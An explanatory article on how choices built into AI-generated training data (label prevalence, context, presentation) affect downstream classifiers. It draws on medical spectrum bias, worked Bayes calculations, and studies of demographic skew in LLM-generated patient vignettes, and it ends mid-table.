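# How assumptions built into AI-generated training data shape the models trained on it

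## Generated training data and the assumptions it carries

Generated training data, or synthetic data, consists of examples that a model or other procedure produces to train another model. The producer is called the *generator*, and any model trained wholly or partly on its examples is a *downstream model*. Developers use generated data when real examples are private, rare or expensive to label, and lately also because the supply of usable web text is levelling off. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard component of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They contribute a collection of 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text rewritten by a language model.

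Real examples contain some facts about the world that nobody has to specify, such as how many patients are seriously ill, who they are and how they describe their symptoms. In generated examples, a line in the prompt, a default in the code or the generator's tendencies determine each of these, and the downstream model learns from the result.

### The clinic and the three factors

Suppose 5% of the patient messages a clinic receives need same-day care, and the clinic wants a model to flag them. It has no labelled messages it may use, so it asks a language model to write some. It requests equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages because that is the obvious choice.

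The 5% is a made-up round figure, but a plausible one. Lanham, Leykum and Pugh (2018), in *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication*, read 70 message threads from clinics for US veterans and found urgent medical questions in three, about 4%. That sample is tiny and dates from 2013. In a much larger sample, reported in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians found a hazard in 8.2% of 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers had already screened out purely administrative messages, so the share in the full inbox was probably lower.

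Write y for the label (urgent or not), c for the context and x for the features, here the text of the message. The joint distribution gives how often each combination of the three occurs, and the rules of probability always allow this split:

P(y, c, x) = P(y) × P(c|y) × P(x|y,c)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor corresponds to one kind of assumption:

- P(y) is the *prevalence*, or base rate: the share of cases in each class. For urgent messages it is 5%.
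- P(c|y) is the *context*: who is involved, where, and what surrounds the case. Among urgent messages, how many come from new mothers, and how many from parents writing about a child?
- P(x|y,c) is the *presentation*: how an urgent message from a new mother actually reads, including its severity, symptoms, wording and typicality.

Together they make up the *case mix*, the blend of easy, hard, typical and borderline cases. The generated messages have their own distribution, Q, with the same three factors, and any of them can differ from its counterpart in P while the others match. Some factors are easier to check than others. Anyone can count the urgent messages in a file, but comparing the generator's presentation with the real one requires real messages, which the clinic lacked.

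### Ways of generating examples

The simplest way to generate labelled data is to ask a language model for examples of a chosen label. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) picks a label uniformly at random and puts it into a prompt for the model to complete. For a favourable film review, the prompt is "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark. *Fabricator* (2023) gives a similar example, which requests 500 reviews of each sentiment. With this method, a person sets the prevalence of each label, usually without much thought, and the model determines how each label is presented.

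A prompt can specify the context for generated text or leave it to the model. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023), the researchers gave the model a separate prompt, "Imagine you are a movie reviewer on the IMDB platform", before asking for a review. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) left the setting open in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, where they asked ChatGPT for New York Times articles on given topics. They used a classifier to estimate where each story took place, and it placed 68% in North America and 0.69% in Africa. The newspaper's real articles also leaned heavily towards North America, so that skew alone does not show that the generator introduced a bias. The tennis articles are stronger evidence, because the real ones featured North America much more than Oceania, while the generated ones featured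 Oceania more.

Yu and colleagues' remedy was to specify a subtopic, length, style and location in every prompt, picking the values at random so that the generator did not choose them. The resulting data was spread fairly evenly across six continents, which does not match the newspaper's distribution either. Medical researchers also specify attributes in prompts. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a case study in which the prompts for some 3,000 messages from women recovering from caesareans set both the severity and a profile of the writer.

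A request with no details leaves far more to the model. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared over 1.5 million profiles generated by four language models with official labour statistics. Each prompt combined "Generate a profile for", one of 41 occupations, and "in the United States". The models mostly assigned each occupation a single gender. On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Hispanic workers 17 points too high, and nearly all the generated housekeepers were Hispanic. In the clinic example, the equivalent prompt would ask for "a message a patient might send" together with its label. Unless that prompt set quotas, the model would even decide how common each label is.

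Sampling a model many times reveals its default proportions, but as *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out, it does not settle what the proportions ought to be. Writing a target into the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the output will meet it. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested five models by telling them to describe people of whom 50.5% should be women. Over 1,000 samples, four models produced between 97% and 100% women, and the fifth produced 48%. The only worked example in the instructions was a woman, which may have skewed the results toward women. Drawing the label in code and giving the model the result, as Ye and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

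*Few-shot prompting* gives the model a few real examples to imitate. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (2025) found it in 12 biomedical studies, about a fifth of those reviewed, typically with two to five examples. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), the few-shot prompt differs from the plain request only in adding the phrase "based on examples" and five samples in the target language and with the target label. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related practice, seed expansion, which repeatedly enlarges a small starting set into a large corpus. Whoever picks the examples also chooses presentation and context, perhaps without noticing. If all five urgent samples concern chest pain, chest pain is likely to be over-represented in the generated data.

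The political scientist Halterman (2025), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, took imitation further by continuing a model's training on about 20,000 real tweets about the war in Ukraine. The tweets all came from four accounts in the first two months after the invasion, so the generator learned from a narrow context. In another experiment, Halterman wrote two to six headlines for each type of police action and had a model turn them into roughly 1,600 news stories, each labelled according to its headline. Only 0.45% of sentences in the real articles describe arrests, so labelling enough of them by hand would have been slow. When Halterman plotted the generated stories against the real ones, the generated stories lacked any about party politics or a disputed temple site. The omission was unintentional and would have been hard to spot without the real articles for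 comparison.

Training data can also be generated by rewriting real records. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, calls this "source rephrasing" and distinguishes it from writing from scratch. Niklaus and colleagues tested prompts that turn a web page into a list of questions and answers, a table, a tutorial or a maths problem. Topics and facts come mostly from the source, so how often topics appear, and in what context, carries over from the source collection, while the presentation changes. The choice of source still matters, and by default Niklaus and colleagues used pages that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational quality. In a medical case from Apartsin and Aperstein, a model rewrote 1,200 tidy symptom descriptions with repetition, digressions and personal stories, at two levels of noise, and kept the original diagnosis as the label.

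Interpolation creates new records between real ones. For numerical records a and b of the same class, the new record is a + λ(b − a), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A 60-year-old with a temperature of 38.0 and a 70-year-old with 39.0 might yield a 65-year-old with 38.5. Sentences can't be averaged this way, but *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) describes a similar method for text, in which a language model recombines and alters attributes of real texts much as a genetic algorithm does. A person decides how many new examples to create for each class, often to increase the number in a rare class. Numerical interpolation never leaves the range of the real records, so it cannot produce a kind of emergency missing from them. Recombination can produce texts with attributes that rarely occur together.

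| Procedure | Prevalence | Context | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a chosen label | Person, often equal shares by default | Model, unless the prompt names it | Mostly model |
| Asking without details | Model | Model | Model |
| Giving a few examples | Person, through the labels requested | Person's examples, extended by the model | Person's examples, extended by the model |
| Rewriting real records | Source records, after a person's selection | Source records, after a person's selection | Model, on a person's instructions |
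| Interpolating between records | Person | Real records, recombined | Real records, blended |

### What a flag is worth

Back to the clinic, which now has its downstream model. *Sensitivity* is the share of urgent messages that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves alone. Say both are 90%. Neither figure depends on how many messages are urgent, provided that the messages within each class stay the same in kind. (When they do not, the result can be spectrum bias, a misleading estimate of accuracy.)

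A nurse looking at a flag wants a different number, the *positive predictive value*: the probability that a flagged message really is urgent. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(urgent|flag) = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the generated set, where half the messages are urgent:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

In the clinic, where 5% are:

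(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

Out of 1,000 real messages, 50 are urgent, and the model flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 non-urgent messages, so 45 of the 140 flags the nurse gets are correct. The model tells the two classes apart exactly as well as before, and the drop occurs because there are now 19 non-urgent messages for every urgent one.

Ninety percent is also generous. On the Medicaid messages, the best balanced single tool that Basu and colleagues tested had a sensitivity and specificity of about 59% each. At the study's prevalence of 8.2%, roughly one flag in nine would be correct.

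The same change worsens *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A flag multiplies the odds of urgency by 0.9/0.1, or 9. This turns the generated set's even odds into 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, but turns the clinic's odds of 1 to 19 into 9 to 19, or 32%. A downstream model that attaches "90% likely" to its flags is therefore well calibrated on the generated set and badly overconfident in the clinic. Because only the starting odds have changed, anyone who knows the true prevalence can correct the probability with a short formula.

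All this assumes *label shift*, in which the class proportions differ between training and use but the cases within each class look the same (Q(y) differs from P(y), but Q(c,x|y) equals P(c,x|y)). Under *conditional shift*, the cases within a class differ as well. For example, the generator's urgent messages might describe crushing chest pain in full sentences, while many real patients write only that they feel "off" since changing their pills. Sensitivity might then drop to 60%. With specificity unchanged, 24% of flags would be right, and the clinic would miss 20 of its 50 urgent messages instead of 5. Adjusting the odds would not fix this, because the model never learned to recognize the signs of urgency in such messages.

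Real and constructed messages seem to differ both in how often they involve hazards and in how they are worded. Basu and colleagues compared 2,000 real messages with 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. Hazards made up 65.9% of the scripted set and 8.2% of the real one, while colloquialisms appeared in 20% of scripted messages and 59% of real ones. The comparison pools hazardous and harmless messages, so some of the gap in wording could come from the different proportions of hazards. It also shows that people make these assumptions without help from AI. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, wrote 60 patient messages by hand because text from language models "struggled to match realistic patient tone and style". They took care over tone and style, but put exactly ten messages at each of six levels of urgency.

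### Three views

The first view is that a downstream model inherits the generator's distortions by default; *BeyondWeb* makes this criticism of data written from scratch. The second is that wrong proportions are an ordinary statistical error that developers can correct after training. The third is that designed data can represent the world better than collected data because, as Apartsin and Aperstein argue, a designer can deliberately include rare and dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

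The effect of a distortion depends largely on whether it is in P(y) alone, where the clinic's arithmetic applies, or inside the classes, and on what training does to it. *Inheritance* means that the downstream model's behaviour moves towards a distortion in its data, and *amplification* means that the model's distortion ends up larger than the one in the data. A model might also weaken the distortion. Can developers tell which will happen by inspecting the examples before training? How would a designer know the right distribution without collecting real cases? If the test messages come from the same generator as the training messages, what would reveal the mistake?

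## Spectrum bias: why measured accuracy depends on which cases are tested

The clinic's model kept its sensitivity and specificity only because the kinds of messages within each class didn't change. In medicine, the kinds of cases often vary. A test's measured sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients who have it, and its specificity depends on which other conditions the remaining patients have, so two well-run studies of the same test can report quite different figures.

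### A cancer test that failed

In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein tried to explain why many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. They reviewed a series of published evaluations and found two main faults. Some investigators had not kept the test result and the final diagnosis independent, so the two agreed more often than they should have. Others had studied too narrow a range of patients. One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's two examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel cancers release into the blood.

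*Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, 1994) describes an early study that measured CEA in 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in patients with various other conditions, so CEA seemed useful for diagnosing bowel cancer, and perhaps for screening. When later studies included people with earlier-stage bowel cancer, and people with other cancers or digestive diseases, the test's accuracy "plummeted" and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis. It is still used as part of the follow-up of patients already known to have the disease.

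The early researchers showed that CEA could separate advanced cancer from good health, and nothing in this story suggests that they miscounted. But as Jaeschke and colleagues remark, almost any test can do that. Doctors need help telling an early tumour from an inflamed bowel. Failing the easy comparison would have been a good reason to drop CEA, but passing it was weak evidence that the test would work in practice.

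Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about the "spectrum" of patients, and other researchers later coined the phrase "spectrum bias" based on their discussion, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). The paper also explains the mechanism clearly.

### Why borderline cases matter

Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous trait. Call a person's true value of the trait X. For diabetes, X might be true fasting glucose, with the disease present at 7.0 millimoles per litre or above. Nobody can observe X directly, so a test produces an estimate, Z, which equals X plus some error, and flags the person if Z is 7.0 or above.

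Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5. The figure is made up, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

- The test misses a person whose true value is 9.0 only if the error is below −2.0, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.
- It misses a person at 7.2 whenever the error is below −0.2, which happens 34% of the time.
- It wrongly flags a person at 6.8 equally often, 34% of the time.
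- It almost never flags a person at 5.0.

If a sample includes 100 people with diabetes, half at 7.2 and half at 9.0, the test finds about 33 of the first 50 and all of the others, so its sensitivity is 83%. If it also includes 100 people without diabetes, half at 6.8 and half at 5.0, the specificity is 83% too. Both figures rise to almost 100% if the investigators leave out everyone at 7.2 and 6.8, even though the instrument, the threshold and the measurement errors are the same. The prevalence is also still 50%, so a reader who checked only the class proportions would not notice the change.

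A case can be hard to classify because it lies near a threshold or because another condition resembles the target disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that few markers are specific to one disease, so similar conditions produce false alarms. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP) is a hormone that rises in heart failure, but also in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. Emergency doctors measure it in patients with sudden breathlessness. At a common cutoff, BNP had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76% across all such patients. Among those whose diagnosis the doctors found uncertain, sensitivity was 88% and specificity was 55%. Specificity was higher in the full group largely because it included patients who plainly did not have heart failure, and these patients had the least need for the test.

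Accuracy can also vary with characteristics that seem to have little to do with severity. An exercise test for coronary artery disease had a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, and of 3.8 in people with higher pressure. The *positive likelihood ratio*, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease; for the clinic's model it was 9. The *negative likelihood ratio*, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, is the corresponding factor for a negative result. Blood pressure is part of the context, c, in the notation of the clinic example, and the test will appear more accurate in a study that recruits mostly people with normal pressure.

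### Two simulations and a doctor's choice

In their first simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues gave X a bell-shaped distribution and slid the curve up or down while keeping the threshold at 7. Sliding it up makes the disease more common and also changes how close ill and healthy people tend to be to the threshold. At a prevalence of 2.3%, the lowest they illustrate, the threshold is two standard deviations above the average. The shape of the curve then implies that about 73% of people with the disease are within half a standard deviation of the threshold, compared with under 5% of people without it. At a prevalence of 50%, the figure is 38% for both groups.

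As the disease becomes rarer, the remaining cases are mostly borderline and the non-cases are mostly clear, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. Over the simulated range, each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. Moving a test from a hospital, where doctors have already selected patients who seem ill, to screening people without symptoms should have roughly this effect.

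The second simulation used a distribution with two humps, one for people who are clearly well and one for people who are clearly ill, with few in between. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation at the same prevalence. Someone who applied the second simulation's figures to a population like the first's would expect 96% of positive results to be correct, but only 81% would be. Knowing the true prevalence would not prevent this error, because it is 20% in both populations.

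Two humps can appear when investigators recruit ill and healthy people from different places, such as a hospital ward and the surrounding community. Researchers call this a *case-control design*. The alternative is to test everyone who arrives with a certain complaint and find out afterwards who had the disease.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with an imaginary family doctor, Dr B, who is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. About 10% of such patients have one. Dr B finds two reports:

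| | Case-control study | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic; 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic | A cross-section, 10% of them infected |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Correct flags per 1,000 patients | 97 | 72 |
| False flags per 1,000 patients | 27 | 72 |
| Positive predictive value at 10% prevalence | 78% | 50% |

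The controls came from an orthopaedic clinic, so presumably few of them had a viral cold, the condition Dr B most needs to tell apart from a bacterial infection. Dr B could apply Bayes' rule correctly, with the right prevalence, and still give antibiotics because of a test result that is about as informative as a coin toss.

The 92% specificity in the example's second pair of figures looks too low. Those figures are supposed to illustrate the first simulation, in which specificity is already 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rises as the disease gets rarer, so at 10% it should be above 95%. Even at 95%, the positive predictive value would be 62%, and a higher specificity would raise it further. If the test followed the simulation, the main problem for Dr B would be missed infections, with 28 missed in every 100 instead of the 3 expected from the case-control study.

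The cervical smear, a real test, shows the pattern more convincingly. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reanalysed data on 1,781 women who had both a smear and a direct examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if it looked abnormal. Among women attending for routine screening, 5% had disease, and the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women referred because of an earlier abnormal result, 62% had disease, and the smear had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%.

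Some of that gap came from the people reading the slides. In routine work they knew each woman's history and may have read a referred patient's slide with more suspicion. When pathologists read the same slides without that information and settled their disagreements, sensitivity was 75% and specificity 92% for screening, compared with 89% and 77% for referrals. The difference in specificity shrank from 34 points to 15. Since some difference remained, who was tested probably mattered too.

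### How large the effect is

Reviewers who compare many studies usually combine sensitivity and specificity into one number, the *diagnostic odds ratio*. It is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result among people without it:

Diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

The clinic's model has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 / (1/9), or 81. A worthless test has a ratio of 1. To find out whether a feature of study design matters, reviewers take studies of the same test and divide the ratio in those with the feature by the ratio in those without it. The result is called the *relative* diagnostic odds ratio, and a value above 1 means that the feature is associated with higher measured accuracy.

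In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues did this for 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests. Evaluations that recruited diseased people and controls separately had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, tripling its odds ratio corresponds to measuring about 94% for both. In the clinic, that four-point difference would lead the nurse to expect 45% of flags to be right instead of 32%.

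Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. They also separated case-control studies that recruited severe cases and healthy controls from those that avoided such extremes. Several of their results bear on the choice of patients:

| Choice of patients | Studies | Relative diagnostic odds ratio | 95% interval |
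|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 5 | 4.9 | 0.6–37.3 |
| Other case-control designs | 37 | 1.1 | 0.4–3.4 |
| Patients prone to misleading results left out | 85 | 0.9 | 0.6–1.3 |
| Patients not recruited consecutively | 173 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.1 |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | 36 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |

The 4.9 estimate fits the theory best but has the weakest support. It rests on five studies in two meta-analyses. The overestimate was severe in one, which covered a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, and much smaller in the other, which covered a questionnaire about drinking. The interval runs from a substantial underestimate to a 37-fold overestimate. It is wider than Lijmer's partly because Rutjes and colleagues used a statistical model that lets the effect differ between meta-analyses, which it evidently does.

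The 1.1 for less extreme designs is only weak evidence that the bias comes from recruiting extreme cases rather than from recruiting the two groups separately, because its interval is also wide. If the threshold argument is right, leaving out difficult patients should make a test look better, but on average it made no detectable difference (0.9). Poor reporting may partly explain this, because Rutjes and colleagues could not adequately examine how patients were selected or how ill they were. Many of the exclusions may also have removed too few patients to matter.

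The 0.5 for referred patients goes in the opposite direction from the CEA example, for a related reason. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that patients who are very likely to have the disease skip the test and go straight to treatment or a definitive examination, and that doctors never refer the very unlikely ones, which leaves the difficult cases in the middle. A narrow range of patients can therefore make a test look worse as well as better, depending on which patients are missing.

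All these figures share a limitation because the diagnostic odds ratio can hide changes in sensitivity and specificity that go in opposite directions. The cervical smear's ratio was about 37 in screening and 20 in the referral clinic, less than a twofold difference, even though its sensitivity was 23 percentage points higher in the clinic and its specificity was 34 points lower. Dr B's two reports, however, differ by a factor of about 35, far more than either average in the record, so the example shows how large the difference can get rather than its usual size.

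Sometimes the choice of controls hardly matters. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a test for the disease, then excluded four that had included controls not suspected of having it. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and overall performance did not change materially. The test detects the bacterium's DNA, so it is plausible that few other conditions could be mistaken for the disease. But five studies are few, and the interval for sensitivity was wide, from 59% to 92%. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, judged the evidence on distorted selection of participants to be limited, and the evidence still does not provide a correction factor for new tests.

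### Why accuracy varies with prevalence

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a larger body of evidence from studies that did not use a case-control design, an analysis of 23 meta-analyses covering 416 such studies. In 8 of the 23, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Some individual differences were very large. For a type of scan that detects clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% where prevalence was lowest (25%) to 98% where it was highest (82%), while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

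Pooling 6,909 studies from the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, gives a clearer trend. The odds that a test detected a person with the disease were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest (95% interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds that it cleared a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have 93% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest. Both changes are in the direction that the first simulation predicts.

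Prevalence alone cannot change sensitivity or specificity, because each is a proportion within a single class. When either one changes with prevalence, something else must be changing too.

Referral is an obvious possible reason that measured accuracy varies with prevalence. Rheumatoid arthritis is uncommon and usually mild among a family doctor's patients, but common and often severe among a specialist's. Looking for deformed joints will therefore detect a larger share of the specialist's cases. Prevalence may also affect accuracy by raising people's expectations of disease, which influence how they interpret ambiguous results, as with the smear readers who knew which women had been referred.

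An imperfect reference diagnosis can make a test's measured accuracy vary with how common the illness is, even when the test and the kind of patients stay the same. For example, a perfect test might be judged against a reference method that recognises every ill person but wrongly labels 1% of healthy people as ill. If 50 people in 1,000 are ill, the reference method reports about 60 cases, of which roughly 10 are false. The perfect test finds only the 50 real cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 84%. If 500 are ill, there are only 5 false cases, and the apparent sensitivity is 99%.

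These explanations are hard to separate in practice because many studies describe their patients poorly. Prevalence is still a useful clue. A doctor whose patients have a 5% chance of disease should be wary of a study in which 45% had it, because the study's patients probably differed in other ways too.

### "Bias" or "effect"

Researchers still disagree about what to call this variation in accuracy. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect". They argue that a test's performance really does differ between subgroups and that investigators should report results separately for each type of patient. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the same term because they regard the variation as inherent in testing. If a smear detects 70% of disease in one group and 93% in another, both figures may be correct.

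*Spectrum bias*, an article written from the family doctor's point of view, keeps the older term and uses it to describe how a change in case mix affects a test's performance. Published figures tend to be weighted averages over broad populations, and they may be wrong for the kind of patient the doctor is seeing.

Following earlier work by Goehring and colleagues, Elie and Coste tried to give "effect" and "bias" separate meanings. They call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between subgroups an effect. It becomes a bias if the likelihood ratios also differ, because the probability of disease estimated from a given result will then be wrong for some patients. In their data on routinely read smears, a woman's age produced an effect but no detectable bias, since it was associated with sensitivity and specificity but, after adjustment for other factors, not detectably with the likelihood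 ratios.

The distinction is less firm than it sounds. For any test that carries information, the two likelihood ratios together determine both sensitivity and specificity:

specificity = (LR+ − 1) / (LR+ − LR−)

Here LR+ and LR− are the positive and negative likelihood ratios, and sensitivity then follows from either one. If sensitivity or specificity truly changes, at least one of the ratios must also change. If a study finds an effect but no bias, the change was too small, or measured too imprecisely, to show up in the ratios.

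Much of the dispute goes away once someone says what the number is for. The 97% may accurately describe the patients in the study, but it is biased as a forecast for Dr B's surgery. Developers who quote a model's accuracy nearly always mean it as a forecast, so "bias" is the better word in their case.

### From patients to generated examples

Doctors usually see patients before knowing the diagnosis, whereas case-control investigators select people whose diagnosis is already known. A developer who asks a generator for 500 urgent messages and 500 non-urgent ones also fixes the labels first. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), explains that when investigators sample people with and without a disease separately, they cannot use the sample to estimate how common the disease is. The sample also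 tends to contain people whose disease status is more clear-cut than in practice, because the investigators did not draw it from a population whose status was still unknown.

Both consequences carry over to generated data. A model asked for an "urgent" message tends to write one that is recognisably urgent, and a model asked for a non-urgent one tends to write a question about a repeat prescription. The patient who feels "off" after changing pills fits neither request well. Requests with two labels and no instruction about difficulty will probably produce the two-humped distribution of the second simulation. Almost any model would look more accurate than it is on a test set made this way.

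The equal numbers also have a medical precedent. When the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy and colleagues introduced sensitivity and specificity in 1947, they used about as many cases as controls. The yes-or-no format that became standard also required a definite diagnosis for every patient, which excluded uncertain cases from the research. Researchers still use such designs despite decades of warnings. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* counted 57 case-control studies and only 18 cross-sectional ones, and rated all 57 at high risk of bias because of how they chose patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review for radiologists, describes the typical participants as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". It warns that the design can inflate the measured performance of AI systems that read scans. Those scans come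 from real patients, so the problem can occur without synthetic data.

Medical figures such as the threefold overestimate do not carry over to generated test sets. They come from studies of real people, and even the healthiest control had real blood, with irregularities that nobody would think to specify. A generated message can be unlike anything a patient would write, so generated sets may differ from practice in ways that medical ones do not. They could also differ less, because a developer can ask a generator for borderline cases, while a hospital has to wait for them.

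Generated messages also get their labels differently. In the cervical study, examination and biopsy established who was ill, independently of the smear when the pathologists worked blind. The label on a generated message is usually just the instruction that produced it. If the generator writes an "urgent" message that no nurse would consider urgent, there is no independent check to reveal the mistake. The labels are least certain for borderline messages.

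In generated data, prevalence also stops being a useful clue to the kinds of cases included. Among real patients, a high prevalence often indicates referral and more severe disease, but here someone sets the proportion in a prompt or script. Changing it from 50% to 5% need not make the messages any more realistic.

The largest difference is that the choice of cases can change a downstream model itself. When researchers tried the CEA assay on 36 people with advanced cancer, the choice of patients distorted the estimate of how well the assay worked but did not change the assay. A downstream model learns from its examples, so if they are all clear-cut, it may never learn where the boundary between urgent and non-urgent cases lies.

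## The view that a generator's assumptions are inherited by default

The argument for this view is that language models learn from text, where some kinds of patient appear more or less often than they do in reality. When asked for an example patient, a model describes the typical case. Another model trained on thousands of these examples has no other source for the true rates, so it learns that the typical case is more common than it is. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, measured this kind of skew in patients written by GPT-4 and warned against training other models on them.

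The argument makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that generators produce distorted data, which researchers can test by counting what generators write. The second is that models trained on this data inherit the distortion. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because many of these models have already learned something about the same diseases from real text, which might offset a skewed training set. To test it, researchers need to train models on skewed output and measure what they do. The evidence on generated patients is relevant only to the first claim.

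### Counting generated patients

Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 for short descriptions of patients with 18 conditions. They ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each per condition and compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 81% of the descriptions were of a Black woman. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but the difference is far too small to explain that share. Where the descriptions specified a gender, 97% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect both sexes about equally, GPT-4 mostly described men.

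In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They generated 36,000 vignettes, covering as many conditions as the GPT-4 study, and subtracted each group's real share from its generated share. The median over-representation of Black patients was 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The results varied widely between conditions, and for some conditions Black patients were under-represented.

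The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4 on race and about the same on gender. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini, 16 with DeepSeek-R1 and 12 with GPT-4. For gender, the counts were 10, 12 and 12. The GPT-4 figures come from the older paper instead of a fresh run. The newer prompts also specified a US patient, which probably matters little because Zack and colleagues got similar results from GPT-4 with and without a mention of the country.

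A check for repetitive text would have missed all this, because the vignettes described much the same patients in different words. Docking and colleagues compared the wording of vignettes within each group and found that fewer than one pair in 1,000 were near-duplicates.

A different default appears when the prompt names no disease. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4 for 250 UK patients each and compared them with the 2021 census of England and Wales. Men made up 64.7% of the first group and 92.8% of the second. Neither model produced anyone over 56 or anyone under 25, although people under 25 are 29% of the population. The small GPT-4 model used only nine full names for its 250 patients and called 186 of them John. Some of this may come from the prompt, which told the model that it was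 only pretending to be a patient, since John Smith is a common placeholder name. The census is also an imperfect comparison for patients, but real patients tend to be older than the general population, so a better comparison would show a larger shortage of older people.

Models differ in how their output is skewed, sometimes in opposite directions, so a developer who knows that generators are biased still doesn't know the direction of a particular model's bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,289 cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B written by three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Ernie's cases included far too many men for all three diseases. Its diabetes cases also included too many patients with little education (84%, compared with 45.5% in national data), whereas Qwen's included too few (15%).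 Ethnic minorities were over-represented in Qwen's cases and absent from Baichuan's.

*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these datasets, 140,000 health records generated by seven open models of 1.8 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The larger models wrote more complete records but also exaggerated majorities more. Noise may explain part of this pattern, because the smallest model completed only 63% of its records properly, and a generator that often strays from the task can look more diverse by accident.

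| Cases requested | Group counted | Generated | Real | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
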